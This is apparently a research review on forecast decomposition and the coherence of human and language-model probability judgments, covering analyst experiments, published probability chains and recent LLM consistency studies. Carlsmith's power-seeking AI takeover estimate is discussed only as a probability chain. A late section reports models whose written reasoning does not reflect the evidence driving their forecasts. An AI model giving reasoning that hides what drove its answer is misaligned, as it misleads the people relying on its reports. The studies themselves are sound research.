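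Collins and colleagues also found that weighting forecasters by their coherence worked less well when the questions were asked in a way that made coherence trivial. A formal decomposition makes coherence trivial, so a forecaster's coherence is no longer useful for deciding how much to trust her.

Ho compared many ways of combining forecasts in *Developing and Validating a Method of Coherence-Based Judgment Aggregation*. Using only the most coherent people's forecasts worked best among the methods based on people's test performance, but a statistical method that ignored differences in test performance did better.

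A different technique is to adjust the answers themselves to make them coherent. If the rules involve only addition, moving an incoherent set of probabilities to the nearest coherent set always reduces its total squared error. In the moon example, where the true values are 1, 0 and 1, the total falls from 0.140 to 0.127. But the estimate for Armstrong worsens from 0.80 to 0.73. A forecaster who cares about one question, and answered the others only to help with it, could easily end up with a worse answer. The guarantee doesn't cover chains of conditional probabilities, because their rule is multiplication.

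### Fifty intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies teach their own method for breaking up a problem, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. An analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 to 2. She adds up only the negative ratings and prefers the hypothesis with the total closest to zero.

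This rule ignores all evidence in a hypothesis's favor, however carefully the analyst rates it, and this can give strange results. Suppose four pieces of evidence are highly consistent with one hypothesis and a fifth is highly inconsistent with it. That hypothesis scores −2. A rival with almost no support and one mild inconsistency scores −1 and wins.

An experiment published in 2018 tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts. Researchers randomly assigned half to use it, just after training, and let the others work as they pleased. The analysts had to judge which of four tribes, two friendly and two hostile, a detained person belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, and which of those characteristics the person had. Each analyst gave a probability for each tribe, then one for the person being friendly and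 one for the person being hostile.

Because the same people judged the parts and the wholes, it is easy to compute the gap between them.

| Average total of the analysts' probabilities | Without the technique | With the technique |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate tribes | 1.54 | 1.77 |
| Friendly and hostile | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Gap | 0.56 | 0.82 |

Each total should have been 1. The analysts' totals were close to 1 when there were two possibilities, but far above 1 when they judged the four tribes separately, much as people's totals were for the NASA merger. The technique didn't prevent this error and may have made it worse, although the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

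The technique didn't make the analysts more accurate either. The researchers calculated the correct probabilities with Bayes' rule, assuming that the characteristics were independent within each tribe. The average error was 0.21 for analysts working in their own way and 0.26 for those using the technique, another difference that could be due to chance.

The technique did improve one part of the analysis. Analysts rated how useful each characteristic was for identifying the tribe, and the researchers compared these ratings with a formal measure of usefulness. The average correlation was 0.68 with the technique and 0.17 without it. But among analysts who used the technique, those who judged usefulness best gave final probabilities that were hardly more accurate than the others'. It seems that the analysts made little use of their usefulness judgments when they set those probabilities.

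The researchers next adjusted the probabilities for the four tribes to add up to 1, usually by subtracting the same amount from each. This cut the average error across all 50 analysts by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. The same adjustment cut the average error of randomly generated probabilities by about the same percentage, from 0.33 to 0.21. Most of the gain came from removing an overestimate that was obvious from the total, which required no knowledge of the tribes.

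Subtracting equal amounts also leaves the tribes in the same order of likelihood, and ranking them was the analysts' main difficulty. The average correlation between their ranking and the correct one was below 0.3 in both groups. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error further, to 0.09, but giving the more coherent analysts extra weight did slightly worse than weighting everyone equally.

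The adjustment works because it adds a fact known for certain, that the person belongs to exactly one of the four tribes. Decomposing a forecast usually adds more estimates, each with its own error, so evidence that the adjustment improves accuracy is not evidence that decomposition does.

### Three published chains

Some forecasters publish every step of a chain and let the product be their answer. In August 2015 the statistician and journalist Nate Silver did this in an article called *Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom*. To win the Republican presidential nomination, Trump would have to survive:

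- the early free-for-all;
- closer scrutiny before the voting began;
- the first contests, in Iowa and New Hampshire;
- the winnowing of the other candidates;
- the long accumulation of delegates;
- the endgame at the convention.

Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Multiplied together, these give a 1.6% chance of winning the nomination, and Silver announced 2%. By November he put the chance below 20%. Trump won, and in May 2016 Silver published an account of his mistake. He admitted that his early figures had not come from a statistical model, and that there were too few comparable past cases to justify so low a probability.

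*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report the philosopher Joe Carlsmith released in draft in 2021, estimates the risk that AI systems will seize power from humanity by 2070. It uses a chain of premises, each with a probability conditional on the premises before it. The report concerns systems that are highly capable, can make and carry out plans, and understand the effects of gaining power.

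| Carlsmith's premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 0.65 |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 0.80 |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 0.40 |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause enormous damage | 0.65 |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 0.40 |
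| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 |

The product of the premises' probabilities is 5.1%, and Carlsmith reported about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note to the abstract raising his estimate to more than 10%, but he gave no new probabilities for the premises. The new estimate differs from the product of the original probabilities by a residual of at least 0.72 in log-odds. Carlsmith may have changed his mind about the premises too, so the residual doesn't show that he was incoherent. But a reader can no longer tell which premise to dispute. Raising the probability of each of the first five premises by about 15% of its value would double the product.

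*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, contains the longest of the three chains. They used "transformative" to mean AI that can do nearly all valuable human work for no more than it costs to have humans do it. They too presented each probability as conditional on the steps before it.

| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 0.60 |
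| People find a way for the systems to learn faster than humans | 0.40 |
| Running costs fall below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 0.16 |
| Companies develop cheap, capable robots and build them in large numbers | 0.60 |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 0.46 |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 0.70 |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 0.90 |
| War doesn't derail it | 0.70 |
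| Pandemics don't derail it | 0.90 |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 0.95 |

The product is 0.4%, the figure they announced. Without the five possible derailments it would still be only 1.1%, mainly because of the 0.16 for running costs.

In all three cases the original forecast was the product, apart from rounding, so nobody can tell whether the forecasters' overall judgment would have matched it if they had made that judgment separately, before multiplying.

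### Do chains come out too low?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used Silver's forecast as an example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. He argued that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages, assigning each a moderate probability and multiplying those probabilities. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* lists him as one of three critics who think the method reliably underestimates probabilities.

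Yudkowsky mainly objects that people fail to imagine how much they would have learned by the time a later stage arrived. If Trump had survived the first two stages, the theory that he was bound to collapse would have looked doubtful, and his chances of surviving the third should have been much better than they seemed in August 2015.

This effect can be large. Suppose there was a 25% chance that Trump's support was solid, giving him a 95% chance of surviving each stage, and a 75% chance that it was flimsy, giving him a 35% chance at each. His chance of surviving any one stage, without knowing how he did in the others, would be 50%, the figure Silver used. But each success would make solid support more likely. His chance of surviving the second stage after surviving the first would be 64%, and his chance of surviving the sixth after surviving the first five would be 94%. His chance of surviving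 all six would be 18.5%, about twelve times what Silver got by multiplying.

Silver described his figures as chances of surviving each successive stage, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders labelled theirs as conditional. Critics doubt that such labels are enough, because a forecaster can easily write "given the previous steps" at the top of a column and then picture each step happening in today's world.

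The other parts of the charge are that people avoid probabilities close to 1 and that they overlook other routes to the outcome. The published chains give some support to the first. If every step in a chain had the same probability, that probability would have to be 0.50 to give Silver's product, 0.61 to give Carlsmith's, and 0.58 to give Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's. These values are quite similar, although the forecasts concern very different things. Ten steps at Carlsmith's 0.61 would give 0.7%, so most of the difference between his answer and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's comes from the number of steps. Three chains are too few to establish a habit, especially as critics tend to discuss chains with surprisingly low answers. Still, forecasters should probably be worried if they see that their answer depends mostly on how many steps they listed.

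Those who defend chains with properly conditional probabilities, such as jefftk, think Silver chose bad numbers and that the remedy is to choose better ones. They are right as a matter of logic. But Yudkowsky's claim is about what people do in practice, and the experiments on human judgment give some reason to think that conditional probabilities are hard to get right when they depend on one another.

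When the product of the steps' probabilities is lower than someone's intuition, Yudkowsky's argument is one reason to distrust the product. But the intuition may be too high because of the conjunction fallacy, in which case the lower product may be a correction.

A commenter on *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* gives sport as an example of chains of steps working well. The commenter says it seems natural to estimate a team's chance of winning the World Cup by combining its chances in successive games, adjusting for recent results. Yudkowsky says forecasters neglect this kind of adjustment, which is needed because a team that has won three games is probably better than people thought. Sports forecasters also have records of thousands of earlier games to estimate each step from. Carlsmith had no record of AI systems seeking power on a large scale, and Silver had only a handful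 of recent nomination contests.

The form of the breakdown also matters, because listing separate ways something could happen tends to raise the total, as it did when the analysts judged four tribes. Someone with a preferred answer could get a low probability for an AI catastrophe by listing the steps it requires, or a high one by listing the many ways it might happen. A forecaster who tries both and gets similar answers has learned more than one who tries only the first breakdown that came to mind.

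Silver's failed forecast does not settle the argument. Events with a true probability of 2% happen one time in 50, and people remember this forecast partly because it failed. Among 50 events that chains put at 2% each, about one should happen if the forecasts are calibrated, and about five if the true chances average 10%. Even with a gap that large, it would take a fair number of chains to be confident of the difference. The other two forecasts don't provide evidence yet, because their deadlines are 2043 and 2070.

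An experiment could give an answer sooner. The essay on the weak evidence for decomposition proposes that four forecasters spend 20 minutes on each question, randomly assigned either to write out a chain of steps or to forecast in some other way. Working in parallel, they could make 70 forecasts in under six hours, but that would be too few to measure accuracy well. If Brier scores vary from question to question with a standard deviation of about 0.2, comparing 35 forecasts with 35 others would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.13 or more, which is over half the score of someone who always answers 50%.

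Such an experiment would be a better test of whether chains give lower probabilities than direct forecasts. If some people answered each question directly and others answered it through a chain, the researchers could measure the gap in log-odds without waiting for outcomes. They would need the outcomes only to find out which forecasts were closer to the truth.

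## Tests of whether language models' probabilities agree with each other

A researcher can ask a language model for a forecast, then ask for each component in a new conversation where the model has no record of its earlier answers. She can then combine the components and compare the result with the forecast. Psychologists, whose participants remember their earlier answers, have had to disguise repeated questions or ask some people for the forecast and others for the components.

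The separate conversations matter because a model that can see its estimates for the parts can calculate a matching total. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models groups of logically related questions, both in separate conversations and in a single one. In separate conversations, the answers broke the rules of probability more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of the 30 cases and Gemma 4 31B in one case. A model that has just given a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the 2028 presidential election can subtract that from 100% to get the chance that somebody else wins, so its two answers can agree without the second being a separate judgment.

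Much of this research builds on two papers from 2024. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths checked models' judgments about pairs of events against simple probability identities and found deviations much like those in people's judgments. Paleka and colleagues applied similar checks to forecasts and measured each contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. They also found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Potash has since tested whether newer models follow the law of total probability when they have to work out the components from evidence.

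### Five questions about a factory

One of Potash's items concerns an invented textile plant that may close by the end of the year. According to the prompt, claims of this kind are true 30% of the time. Careful sources make up 65% of all sources and are correct in 85% of their reports, while careless sources are correct in 55%. The prompt also gives the sources' past records. Two sources report the plant will stay open, and one reports it will close.

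The model receives five questions, each in a separate call. One asks how likely the plant is to close. Two more ask how likely it is that the Vigoum Gazette, which reported that the plant would stay open, is a careful source, and how likely it is that the Gazette is a careless one. The last two ask how likely the plant is to close if a reliable check shows that the Gazette is careful, and how likely it is to close if the check shows that the Gazette is careless.

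The correct probability that the plant closes is 0.307. If the Gazette is careful, which has a probability of 0.258, the plant has a 0.114 chance of closing, and if the Gazette is careless, which has a probability of 0.742, the chance is 0.374. These components give the same answer, since 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. A model that got all four components right but gave the plant a 0.40 chance of closing would have a residual of 0.41 in log-odds.

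Two models made a mistake like this on an item about 300 batteries from two production lines. The question was how likely a randomly chosen battery would be to keep most of its capacity if a technician charged it slowly. The older line made 54% of the batteries, and 79.1% of its slowly charged ones kept most of their capacity. The newer line made the other 46%, and 38.6% of its slowly charged ones did. The correct answer is the average of those two rates, weighted by each line's share of the batteries, which is 60.5%.

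In separate calls, DeepSeek V4-Pro got all four of these figures right, but it answered the whole question with 0.6735. That is the share of all slowly charged batteries that kept their capacity, and it is too high because most of those batteries came from the older line. DeepSeek would have been right if it had calculated its answer from its own four figures. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 made the same mistake about fast charging.

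### Unstable answers and lasting inconsistency

A single residual may only reflect variation in a model's answers from one call to the next. To check for this, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". If an item's three residuals are 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, they average zero, and the model is probably just unstable. If they are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the model's probabilities disagree in the same direction and by similar amounts in all three wordings.

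Averaging three residuals cuts the noise variance to a third of a single residual's. Potash therefore squares each item's average residual, takes the mean across items, and subtracts a third of the single-residual noise variance. The square root of the result is the typical size of the lasting inconsistency. A model that is noisy but has consistent underlying judgments should score about zero.

| Model | Average gap, in percentage points | Average residual | Lasting residual, with 95% interval | Noise from rewording | Reasoning tokens per answer |
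|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2.1 | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.0 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5 | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 4.9 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
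| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.1 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro showed substantial lasting inconsistency. DeepSeek was nearly exact on most items, so its average residual was fairly low, but it was consistently far off on a few, and the lasting residual gives large misses extra weight.

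Gemini and GLM had the same average residual, but GLM's residuals mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers should shrink them. Gemini's varied just as much but around values other than zero, so averaging would leave much of the inconsistency in place. A fixed correction wouldn't remove it either, because the size and direction of the lasting residual varied from item to item. These estimates have wide intervals because they come from only 57 items.

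### Verbal evidence and linked claims

These newer models mostly satisfied the simple identities in the 2024 papers. When Potash asked for the probability of each possible state of a hidden fact, such as which of three faults a pump had, the median gap between their sum and 1 was at most 0.02 for every model. The models were also nearly exact on simple items that stated all the numbers, which only require calculation.

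The gaps grew when the prompt described frequencies in words, for example by calling a fault rare. But such wording was not enough to cause large gaps by itself, since six of the seven models had average residuals between 0.04 and 0.11 on the verbal pump items.

The models were less consistent on claims that depended on several linked facts, such as a claim that is true only if a publisher has its headquarters in a certain building, publishes a certain author's books, and those books cover certain subjects. When the evidence for such claims was verbal, the average residual reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. It also rose for the two most consistent models, to 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.23 for Opus. For probabilities near 50%, a residual of 0.23 is about six percentage points. Most real forecasts involve verbal evidence and linked facts, so the averages of 1.5 and 1.9 points across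 all items probably understate the gaps these models would show in practice.

People tend to overestimate the chance that several things are all true, and Haiku and DeepSeek may too. On some groups of linked claims, their direct answers were higher on average than the probabilities implied by the components, while Gemini's were lower.

### Which estimate was wrong

Every item has a correct answer, so Potash could measure accuracy as well as agreement. Within each model, items with larger residuals tended to have less accurate direct answers, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large for items with residuals above 0.5 as for items with residuals of 0.1 or less. Some relation is unavoidable, because a residual can't exceed the combined errors of the two estimates. Even so, a user who doesn't know the correct answer can treat a large residual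 as a warning that the direct answer may be inaccurate.

A large residual doesn't show whether to discard the direct or the recomposed estimate. On items with residuals above 0.5, Gemini's direct answers had an average error of 1.68 in log-odds, compared with 1.25 for its recomposed estimates, and the recomposed estimate was better 64% of the time. Haiku's direct answers were better than its recomposed estimates, with an average error of 0.89 against 1.41. DeepSeek's direct answers were also better, at 0.75 against 1.09, mainly because DeepSeek misjudged the hidden fact itself, such as whether a source was careful. GLM's two kinds of estimate had about the same error. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus had too few large residuals for a useful comparison.

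Across all items, the recomposed estimate was closer to the truth only 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. Using it everywhere would have reduced the average error for Gemini, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok, but by no more than 0.07. A small residual was no guarantee of accuracy either. When the two estimates nearly agreed, the direct answer still had an average error of between 0.21 and 0.41. (Some of that error comes from translating words like "usually" into numbers, which affects accuracy but not agreement.)

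### Longer reasoning

Models that reasoned for longer were not more consistent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus wrote the least before answering, while Grok, GLM and Gemini wrote 9 to 18 times as much and had larger residuals. That comparison mixes models from different companies, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within each model. The correlations between reasoning length and residual size ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, and none was distinguishable from zero.

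Models do seem to be more consistent when they reason than when they don't. Filbry and colleagues tested this with Twenty Questions, in which a player identifies an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. They asked models how likely each answer would be for each candidate animal, and multiplied these probabilities to calculate how likely each animal should be. They compared the results with the models' own judgments of how well each animal fitted all the answers so far. With reasoning turned off, the two diverged after a few questions in all five models tested. Turning reasoning on reduced the gap in all three models that allowed it, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

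Reasoning also helped Gemma when the prompt supplied every number needed. In one problem, the correct probability for one of four invented proteins after a laboratory measurement was 0.967. Gemma answered 0.643 without reasoning and 0.967 with reasoning. Potash's results don't conflict with these, because all his models reasoned before answering. His results suggest that once a model has reasoned enough to do the calculation, more reasoning adds little consistency.

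### Forecasts of real events

Potash's prompts contain all the evidence a model needs, and every call includes the same records. Forecasts of real events draw on whatever the model knows or finds, so its answers can diverge more. Real events also have no known correct probabilities, although researchers can still check whether a model's forecasts contradict each other.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) made such checks with stock returns. They showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and divided the next day's return into four bands: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise. In separate sessions, they asked for the probability of each band and of every combination of two or three bands, 14 events in all. They then calculated the largest profit that a trader could guarantee with a Dutch book, a set of bets against the answers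 that wins whatever happens.

In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 to a small fall in a stock's price, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to a small move in either direction. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is only 0.7833. At these odds, a trader can buy bets on the small fall and the small rise and sell a bet on a small move in either direction. With a third of the total stake on each bet, the trader makes about 1.1% of the stake whatever the stock does.

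The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2% of the stake for the most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and 19.9% for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. The percentage also measures how far the answers were from the nearest coherent set. On average, making Mistral's 14 probabilities coherent would have required changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points.

More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between incoherence and Brier score. But the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while incoherence varied about a hundredfold. As with people, general ability might explain much of the link. Some of the models' training data may also have included the stock returns, which would make those models look more accurate than they were.

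Andrews and Sarkar also varied the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B. Its answers became more coherent when the prompt included the frequency of each band over the 60 days. They became much less coherent when the prompt instead told the model to count the days in each band and then adjust the resulting estimates using its judgment. Each session had to repeat the count and the adjustment, which probably gave the answers more chances to diverge. Adding questions that linked two stocks or several days also increased incoherence, and irrelevant details in the prompt could raise it tenfold.

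Filbry and colleagues used questions about politics, business and war, most of them taken or adapted from ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions. They checked whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 1, whether a stricter version of an event ever received a higher probability than a looser one, and whether rewording a question changed the answer. They found contradictions between answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in separate conversations.

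| Question | Answer | Related question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election? | 50% | Will somebody else win? | 55% |
| Will Russia hold 70% or more of Donbass when October 2026 ends? | 60% | Will it hold 75% or more? | 80% |
| Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? | 35% | Will it not do so? | 88% |
| Will direct conflict between India and Pakistan kill at least 1,000 people before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% |

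The violation rates of more than 50% probably overstate the models' inconsistency, because Filbry and colleagues counted every contradiction, however small. The models' answers included some randomness, so the same question might have received different answers if asked twice. Each test of stricter and looser versions involved six questions, any two of which could conflict. Some rewordings also changed a question's meaning. For example, courts can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so those two outcomes may deserve different probabilities. Asking each question several times, as Potash did, would have shown how much of the inconsistency was noise.

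Paleka and colleagues measure the size of a contradiction by the profit a trader could make from correcting it, in an imagined market that rewards traders for improving its probabilities according to a logarithmic score. The trader replaces the two contradictory probabilities with a consistent pair, chosen to give the same profit whatever happens. For Taiwan, this means replacing 35% and 88% with about 21% and 79%, for a profit of 0.079. The election answers would yield 0.0025, about a thirtieth as much, although Filbry and colleagues count each case as one violation.

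Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, reached a much more favorable conclusion using Prophet Arena, a benchmark of questions from prediction markets. They reported that most models correctly handled outcomes that exclude or imply one another. One of their measures takes a series of outcomes, such as bitcoin finishing 2026 above $220,000 and above $200,000, and counts how often a model gives the stricter outcome a probability no higher than the looser one's.

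That test is easier to pass for two reasons. First, a model gets a perfect score if it gives every threshold the same probability. Second, Prophet Arena's prompts include current market prices, which are usually close to consistent, so a model can avoid most contradictions by staying near those prices. The favorable result shows that models can give consistent forecasts when the prompt helps them, but it doesn't contradict Filbry and colleagues' finding about separate conversations without such help.

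### How the form of the request changes the answer

Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, kept the event and evidence fixed and changed only how they asked for the probability. They created 1,000 small populations with known characteristics so they could calculate each correct probability exactly. One of the systems they tested was Jev, a commercial service that returns probabilities for use in automated decisions. Users can ask Jev for the probability of an event or ask it to divide probability among listed options.

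In one case the correct probability was 0.694. Jev gave 0.84 when Chen and Li asked about the event, and 0.97 when they listed the event and its opposite as options. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong decision and 0.10 for declining to decide. Deciding is then worthwhile only if the probability is at least 0.90, so a user would decline after the first request and decide after the second. With these penalties, changing the form of the request changed the decision in 32.8% of cases.

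Random variation explains little of this. The two forms gave answers that differed by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.02 when Chen and Li repeated an identical request. In a version of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, the probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to about 1.8 on average instead of 1. Swapping the order and labels of the "yes" and "no" options cut the excess from 0.80 to 0.44, so much of it came from how the options appeared.

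Chen and Li also calculated how much of the error in two answers their disagreement reveals. The pair's average error is at least half the gap between them. For Jev's 0.84 and 0.97, half the gap is 0.065, but the average error is 0.211 because both answers are too high. Across the four systems they tested, disagreement revealed only 11% to 52% of the error.

Kev, an open decision model, gave answers that agreed more closely between the two forms than Jev's did, but they were less accurate. Kev's answers differed by 0.06 between forms, about a third of Jev's gap, and its average error on the same events was 0.29, compared with 0.19 for Jev. These systems are small or specialised, so the sizes of their errors may not carry over to leading general models.

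Averaging the two answers never gives a worse expected Brier score than picking one of them at random, but it can lead to worse decisions. For Jev, with the same costs as before, decisions cost slightly more when based on the average than when based only on the answer to the question about the event.

### Repairing inconsistent forecasts

Suppose a model gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least five. The smallest change that makes the answers consistent is to move both to 0.45. If the correct probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, this improves both answers. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, it makes the first answer wrong when it had been right.

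In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) use this example to explain why they look at the reasons behind each forecast. They started with ForecastBench questions and had one model write related questions, such as ones about the opposite event or alternative outcomes, and stricter or looser versions of the original. Another model, GPT-5.1, searched the web and forecast each question separately. The researchers then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts in a group, with the reasons for them, and revise each one. The training rewarded accuracy and consistency, and penalised large changes to the original forecasts.

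GPT-5.1's original forecasts were often inconsistent. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but the root-mean-square gap between their total and 1 was about 0.22. For sets of three or more alternative outcomes, the gap was about 0.47. Some of this may reflect different evidence rather than inconsistent judgment, since each forecast had its own web search.

The table compares the trained model with variants of it and with simpler repairs, on 1,587 questions whose outcomes later became known. It shows the change in each measure relative to the original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements.

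| Method | Brier score | Violations of rules that totals must equal 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model without a reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Full trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained model with ten forecasts of the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| Average of ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 with the forecasts and reasons | −5.8% | −18% |
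| Smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| Trained model without the reasons | −2.7% | −82% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent, without the reasons | +4.0% | −100% |

The trained model made forecasts more consistent and more accurate. The gain in accuracy seems to come from training the model on known outcomes and letting it read several researched explanations, rather than from the consistency. Removing the reward for consistency left accuracy about the same, as did replacing the related questions with repeated forecasts of a single question, which gave the model no logical relationships to use. Removing the explanations eliminated most of the gain.

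The two methods that removed every contradiction either barely improved accuracy or reduced it. Yuan and colleagues scored only the original question in each group, and a repair may make that answer less accurate while improving the others. GPT-5.1 did worst when the researchers told it to make the numbers consistent without showing it why it had chosen them. When they showed it the reasons and gave it no list of rules to satisfy, it improved accuracy but left most of the contradictions in place.

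Asking about the opposite event can still help, because models don't always answer the two forms equally well. GPT-5.1's original forecasts had a Brier score of 0.152 on the questions as written and 0.176 on their opposites, although the events and outcomes were the same. Yang and colleagues averaged each forecast with the one implied by the model's answer about the opposite event. This improved the Brier scores of four of the five models tested, but the gains were all below 0.01, within the range they attributed to chance.

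Averaging repeated forecasts reduces some kinds of inconsistency much more than others. With ten forecasts per question, the squared gap fell by 76% for an event and its opposite, but by only 21% for three or more alternatives. If the random errors were independent, averaging should have cut their contribution by 90%, so noise would account for about 85% of the squared gap for opposites but less than a quarter of it for three or more alternatives. Someone who wants probabilities for several competing outcomes therefore can't rely on averaging to make them add up correctly, and would do better to ask for all of them together.

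## Tests of whether written reasoning drives a language model's forecast

A language model's forecast, like the merger forecaster's, can match its written steps whether or not it depends on them. A reader can't tell which from the finished text alone, so a researcher has to change a source in the prompt or a step in the reasoning and see whether the forecast changes as it should.

For Prophet Arena, a benchmark of prediction-market questions, Yang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate how well each model's reasoning carried over into its final probabilities, on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5 scored 3.97 at its high reasoning setting, while Llama 4 Scout scored 2.37 and Llama 4 Maverick 2.14. People who rated 170 explanations without seeing Claude's scores differed from them by only 0.37 points on average. But both sets of ratings measure only whether the forecast seems to fit the text, so a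 model that wrote a good justification for a forecast it had already settled on would score well.

Verbal reasons rarely determine a number, so it is hard to judge whether a forecast follows from them. Before a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal in June 2025, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash received the same ten sources and the same market prices, which gave Madrid about a 74% chance. GPT-4o lowered this to 70%, citing Madrid's line-up problems and new coach. Gemini raised it to 79%, citing the experts' confidence in Madrid and an injury at Al Hilal. Either explanation would have been consistent with moving one point or ten from the market's estimate.

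The ratings aren't closely related to accuracy either. Maverick had a lower rating than Scout but a better Brier score, 0.208 against 0.219. Yang and colleagues' prompt for structured reasoning did not significantly change the Brier score of any of the 12 models they tried it on.

### Removing and inserting evidence

Sarfati and colleagues went further by changing the evidence. They worked mainly with two models trained for forecasting, Eternis-Forecaster 8B and 32B. The questions were open-ended, such as which court would hold the first hearing in a case against a rapper, and most prompts included five news articles. The models reasoned in writing, then gave an answer and the probability that it was right.

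In a test of the 8B model, researchers removed one article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions. They ran each version three times and averaged the stated probabilities. In 460 of the 1,303 removals, the average moved by more than five percentage points. If the written reasoning reflected what the forecast was based on, it should have changed too. In 107 of those 460 cases (23%), the wording of the reasoning changed no more than it did between runs of an identical prompt. Across all the removals, the rank correlation between the change in the forecast and the change in the reasoning was only 0.22.

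The 23% is a rough figure. Some of the 460 shifts were probably due to chance, because each average covers only three runs. If the stated probability varied from run to run with a standard deviation of five points, two such averages would differ by more than five points about 22% of the time with no article removed. Comparing wording is also a crude way to compare reasons, since a completely reworded paragraph can make the same argument and a single changed word can reverse it. Finally, the stated probability is for whichever answer the model gives, so if removing an article led the model to name a different court with the same confidence, the test would record no change in the forecast.

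Sarfati and colleagues also inserted a misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet 4, into the prompts for 489 questions. The 8B model followed the false evidence and cited it on 81% of them. On 15% it mentioned the article but resisted it. It followed the article without mentioning it on only 12 questions, or 2.5%.

That looks much better than the 23%, partly because the standard was easier to meet. The reasoning passed if any of three runs cited the false article, whereas after a removal the reasoning as a whole had to change to pass.

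*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) measured how models' probabilities change when a prompt gains a sentence that should strengthen or weaken a claim. On average, the probabilities moved in the right direction, and those given after strengthening and weakening sentences differed by 35 to 57 points. But the probability didn't change for 16% to 29% of the sentences in the models the researchers ran locally, or for 7% to 15% in the other systems. Models tend to answer in round numbers, so rounding may hide a small shift. The local models' answers to an identical prompt also differed by 8 to 10 points on average. Comparing a single answer with and without a sentence is therefore weak evidence of whether the model took that sentence into account.

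### Reading the model's activations

Sarfati and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to estimate whether the 8B model's answer would be correct. The probes used the model's activations, which are the numbers its network computes as it processes text. The probe they chose was no better than the model's stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it was better calibrated. Its expected calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. When the model said it was about 93% sure, it was right only 70% of the time.

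Calibration improved more with two general-purpose models. Calibration error fell from 0.287 to 0.054 for GLM-4.7-Flash and from 0.255 to 0.102 for GLM-4.5-Air. The researchers didn't test whether the GLM models' reasoning affected their forecasts.

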